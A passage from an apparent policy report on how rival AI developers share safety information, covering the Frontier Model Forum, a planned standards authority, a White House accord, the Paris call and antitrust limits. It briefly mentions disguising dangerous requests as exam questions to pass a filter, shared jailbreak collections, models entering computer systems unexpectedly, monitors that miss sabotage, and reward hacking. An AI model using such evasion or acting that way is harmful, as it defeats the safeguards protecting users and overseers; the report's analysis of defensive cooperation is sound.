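The Frontier Model Forum also restricts what members do with the information. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, evaluating safety and planning for incidents. All of them must serve safety or security. Sematech didn't need such a rule because it wanted its members to profit from the machines it helped improve.

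Suppose one developer finds that disguising a dangerous request as an exam question gets past its filter in 30 of 100 attempts. It can give the prompts to the other five members, which can test them on their own models and train their filters to catch them. A member that used the prompts to advertise its model as harder to trick would break the rules.

The agreement's categories and permitted uses exclude prices, customer lists, release plans, and methods for making models reason better or run more cheaply. They also exclude the more general risks of AI, which other channels already handle.

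Information about capabilities of concern is the hardest category to restrict to safety uses. A developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking skills also tells them how good its next product will be. The rivals may then look for the same ability in their own models, and their engineers will still know it is possible even if a rule limits how they can use the warning.

The permitted uses have a similar weakness. Members may use what they learn to create training data that fixes a known safety gap. If the gap is reward hacking, a member could follow the rule and still improve its product.

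In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance for requests about biology and computer security that could have harmless or harmful purposes. It later said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gave no figures. This claim is weak evidence because the Forum depends on those firms for funding.

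The members have also spent little on joint research. The Forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Sematech, by comparison, had about $200 million a year. The Forum is therefore much more like the airlines' exchange of close-call reports than a research consortium.

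### Telling rivals and telling the authorities

The Forum's brief distinguishes *information sharing* from *incident reporting*. Companies that share information continually exchange what they know with one another. A company that reports an incident notifies a government body about a particular failure, usually because the law requires it. Its rivals learn about the failure only if that body passes the report on.

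The brief warns that companies will share fewer near misses with rivals if doing so also obliges them to report the incidents to a regulator. Airlines' experience supports this, since they built their programme on confidentiality and a promise not to punish those who report. But the warning also suits companies that would like to report less. A government could require reports of serious incidents and still protect the exchange of smaller warnings, which is roughly what the Forum recommends.

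### A standards body run by three developers

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and three proposed functions: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. These details come from unnamed sources and may change.

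It is unclear whether the authority would test models itself, because the functions reported in September could leave testing to certified auditors. The idea for the authority grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in July he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

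An authority's role affects how much developers would learn from one another. An authority that tested every leading model could find a fault that several shared and warn all their developers without naming any of them. But it would also hold unreleased results from direct competitors, each of which would worry about a leak. An authority that only wrote standards and certified auditors would need far less confidential information, but would have less to share.

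The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and by law most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The AI developers also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that this effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The September reports did not specify the authority's enforcement powers. Without a law requiring membership, a developer could presumably leave if it disliked a ruling.

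Voluntary bodies can still have power over their members. All American nuclear operators joined INPO, possibly because they would have struggled to insure their plants otherwise. The authority could gain similar influence if insurers or large customers insisted on its approval.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

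Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an arrangement in which each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which makes sure any problems get fixed.

President Trump's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its members met the six companies on 3 December and set the first dates, which CNA lists, citing a White House statement.

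| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

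Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

If an auditor discovers that one company's monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage, that company's safety team and board will hear about it. Another company may use a similar monitor with the same fault, but the auditor's report doesn't go to competitors.

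The companies could still share some knowledge under the accord, because they also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. At the December meeting, they and the task force discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies can evidently use such meetings to discuss a particular danger, but rivals learn little from a joint reassurance about how the discoveries were made.

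The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could produce six reports that are not comparable. The choice of method can change the results. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR counted cheating.

### The Paris call

In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit reported on it.

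The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, and shut down systems that go wrong. They also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Early warnings would create shared knowledge if they reached other developers in enough detail to act on. But BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

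| Arrangement | Companies | What rivals could learn | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Each other's jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Use the information only for safety and security |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | How to test models and report incidents | Not yet settled |
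| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Good practice, through regular meetings | Hire an auditor and report to the company's own board |
| Paris call | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Whatever companies disclose, and perhaps early warnings | Disclose risks and allow some testing |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all four. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, has signed the accord, or is among the planned authority's founders. So even if every participant kept its promises, these three arrangements would leave out some of the rivals that the American companies worry about most.

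### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can see a developer's secrets without working for a competitor. Among publicly known arrangements, Anthropic's goes furthest, giving METR access to most of its risk team's information. An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model through training, while an auditor who visits before a launch may see only the finished model and the documents the company selects.

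What an embedded evaluator learns at one developer does not automatically reach the others. METR's staff may learn that a safeguard at Anthropic fails in certain conditions, but they have promised to protect Anthropic's confidential information. If METR worked inside several developers, it could use the lesson in its next test without revealing the source, a little like the suppliers' technicians who carried news between steel minimills. The developers would benefit, but they would also have more reason to demand tight control over what evaluators may repeat.

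Each developer also chooses its own evaluator, so an evaluator that asks awkward questions could lose the work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that the two companies have called for external checks while building private oversight systems, which leaves open who will regulate dangerous models. Certification by the planned authority would help only if the authority were independent. Otherwise, three developers would approve the auditors who inspect them and their competitors.

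A state could make outside monitoring compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California released proposals in November 2026 that included independent monitors for AI developers and emergency shutdowns. A developer would find it harder to replace a monitor that had a legal right of access.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing to wait

Rivals that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent.

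He is probably right about ordinary safety research, since the 1984 Act and its 1993 successor already give joint research some protection. A collection of jailbreaks contains no prices, and developers that exchange one can still compete as hard as before.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea. A developer is free to delay its own model, but if several agree not to release new models before a certain date, their customers have to wait and none of the companies has to fear that a rival will release one first.

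The 1984 Act gives such a pact little protection. It generally does not cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research, so if a safety venture also limited its members' capability research, the Act would not protect that limit. The pact would not automatically be illegal, but the companies could face triple damages if a court ruled against them.

Judges might not accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

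An agreed slowdown is also suspect on economic grounds, because developers could profit from it even if it did nothing for safety. In the two-firm model of research, companies that decide together how much research to do will do less of it, and earn more as a result, when little of what each learns reaches the other. But if a more powerful model might cause a catastrophe, the public could gain far more from the delay than customers would lose. Antitrust courts are poorly placed to weigh that gain against that loss, which is a good argument for leaving decisions about pace to a legislature or regulator.

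Some safety standards fall between a shared warning about a risk and an agreement to limit competition. If developers agree on a test of models' hacking ability but each decides for itself how to respond to a high score, they have agreed only on a measurement. If they also agree not to release any model that scores above 80%, they have limited what they sell, even if they call the agreement a safety standard.

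Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that covers only the exchange of information. It would let AI companies tell one another about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. These subjects overlap heavily with the Forum's three categories. Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

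Meserole's testimony suggests that an exemption might be most useful for sharing information about distillation by outsiders who break a developer's terms of service. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about this kind of distillation. It is a security problem because it can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, and it also costs the developer sales. If several developers exchanged the names of suspected customers and all refused to serve them, a company on the list could complain of a boycott. Lehane's confidence about safety work in general therefore leaves room for real doubt about this kind of cooperation.

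### Writing rules for one's competitors

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. His objection, The Straits Times reports, is about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect. Cohere's decision to sign the Paris call, and so make safety commitments alongside larger rivals, is consistent with this position.

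Rules can favour large companies without mentioning size. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Any check whose cost depends on the model will take a larger share of revenue from a company with fewer sales.

Small chipmakers had a similar complaint about Sematech's minimum fee of $1 million. But a chipmaker that stayed out could still sell its chips and eventually buy the improved machines. An AI developer without the authority's approval might lose customers, insurance or government contracts, which would give the authority's founders a power over competitors that Sematech's members never had.

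Hassabis's proposal covers only the most powerful systems, so a small company with less capable models might be exempt from the tests. The company would still need to know who sets the threshold and how to appeal. An authority controlled by three developers would also struggle to show the balance of interests that American law expects of standards organisations.

Other critics think self-regulation will be too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. This objection and Gomez's can both be right, because the largest developers could write rules they already satisfy, which would change little about their own conduct but raise their competitors' costs.

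### Fewer ways to keep the line

The way chipmakers divided tasks helped keep shared work separate from private work, so Sematech's members did not have to rely only on one another's promises. When they improved an etching machine together, its supplier could sell it to all of them, but each member still needed its own recipe to make good chips with it.

| | Sematech | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
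| Who carries improvements between rivals | Equipment suppliers | The Forum, and perhaps evaluators who work for several developers |
| Who controls the results | Usually the supplier, with early access for members | Each developer keeps its intellectual property, and others may use what it shares only for safety |
| Whose staff cross company boundaries | Members' engineers, on loan to a shared factory | Outside evaluators, under contract to one developer |
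| Who checks the arrangement | The members and GAO, the federal auditor | Auditors whom each developer hires |

AI developers have no close equivalent of the equipment supplier. Nvidia sells chips to many of them and has signed the accord, but buying a better chip does not give a developer a better way to stop a model from lying. A company that sold safeguards or monitoring software to every developer would be a closer equivalent. It would want all of them to have its latest version, and no developer could expect to keep an improvement to itself for long.

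Without such a supplier, the Forum depends heavily on its rule about how members use what they receive. Only the company that receives a set of training examples can easily see whether it used them to fix a safety fault or to improve its product. An embedded evaluator could in principle check this if the members gave it that job. The Forum can also rely on its members' interest in future warnings, since the others could stop sharing with a company that broke the rule, just as steel engineers stopped helping anyone who gave nothing back. This incentive works better for a steady exchange of jailbreaks than for a single discovery so valuable that a company would accept losing the others' trust to exploit it.

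Sematech's engineers worked beside competitors and took what they learned back to their own companies, whereas an embedded evaluator enters a developer from outside and cannot take most of what it learns back out. Developers could instead lend safety researchers to a shared laboratory, but those researchers would know a great deal about how their employers train models, and the employers would have to trust them not to disclose it.

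Sematech's public funding also allowed GAO to publish criticisms of the consortium even if its members objected. AI developers fund most of their own arrangements and can set conditions on what outsiders publish, as OpenAI did with METR.
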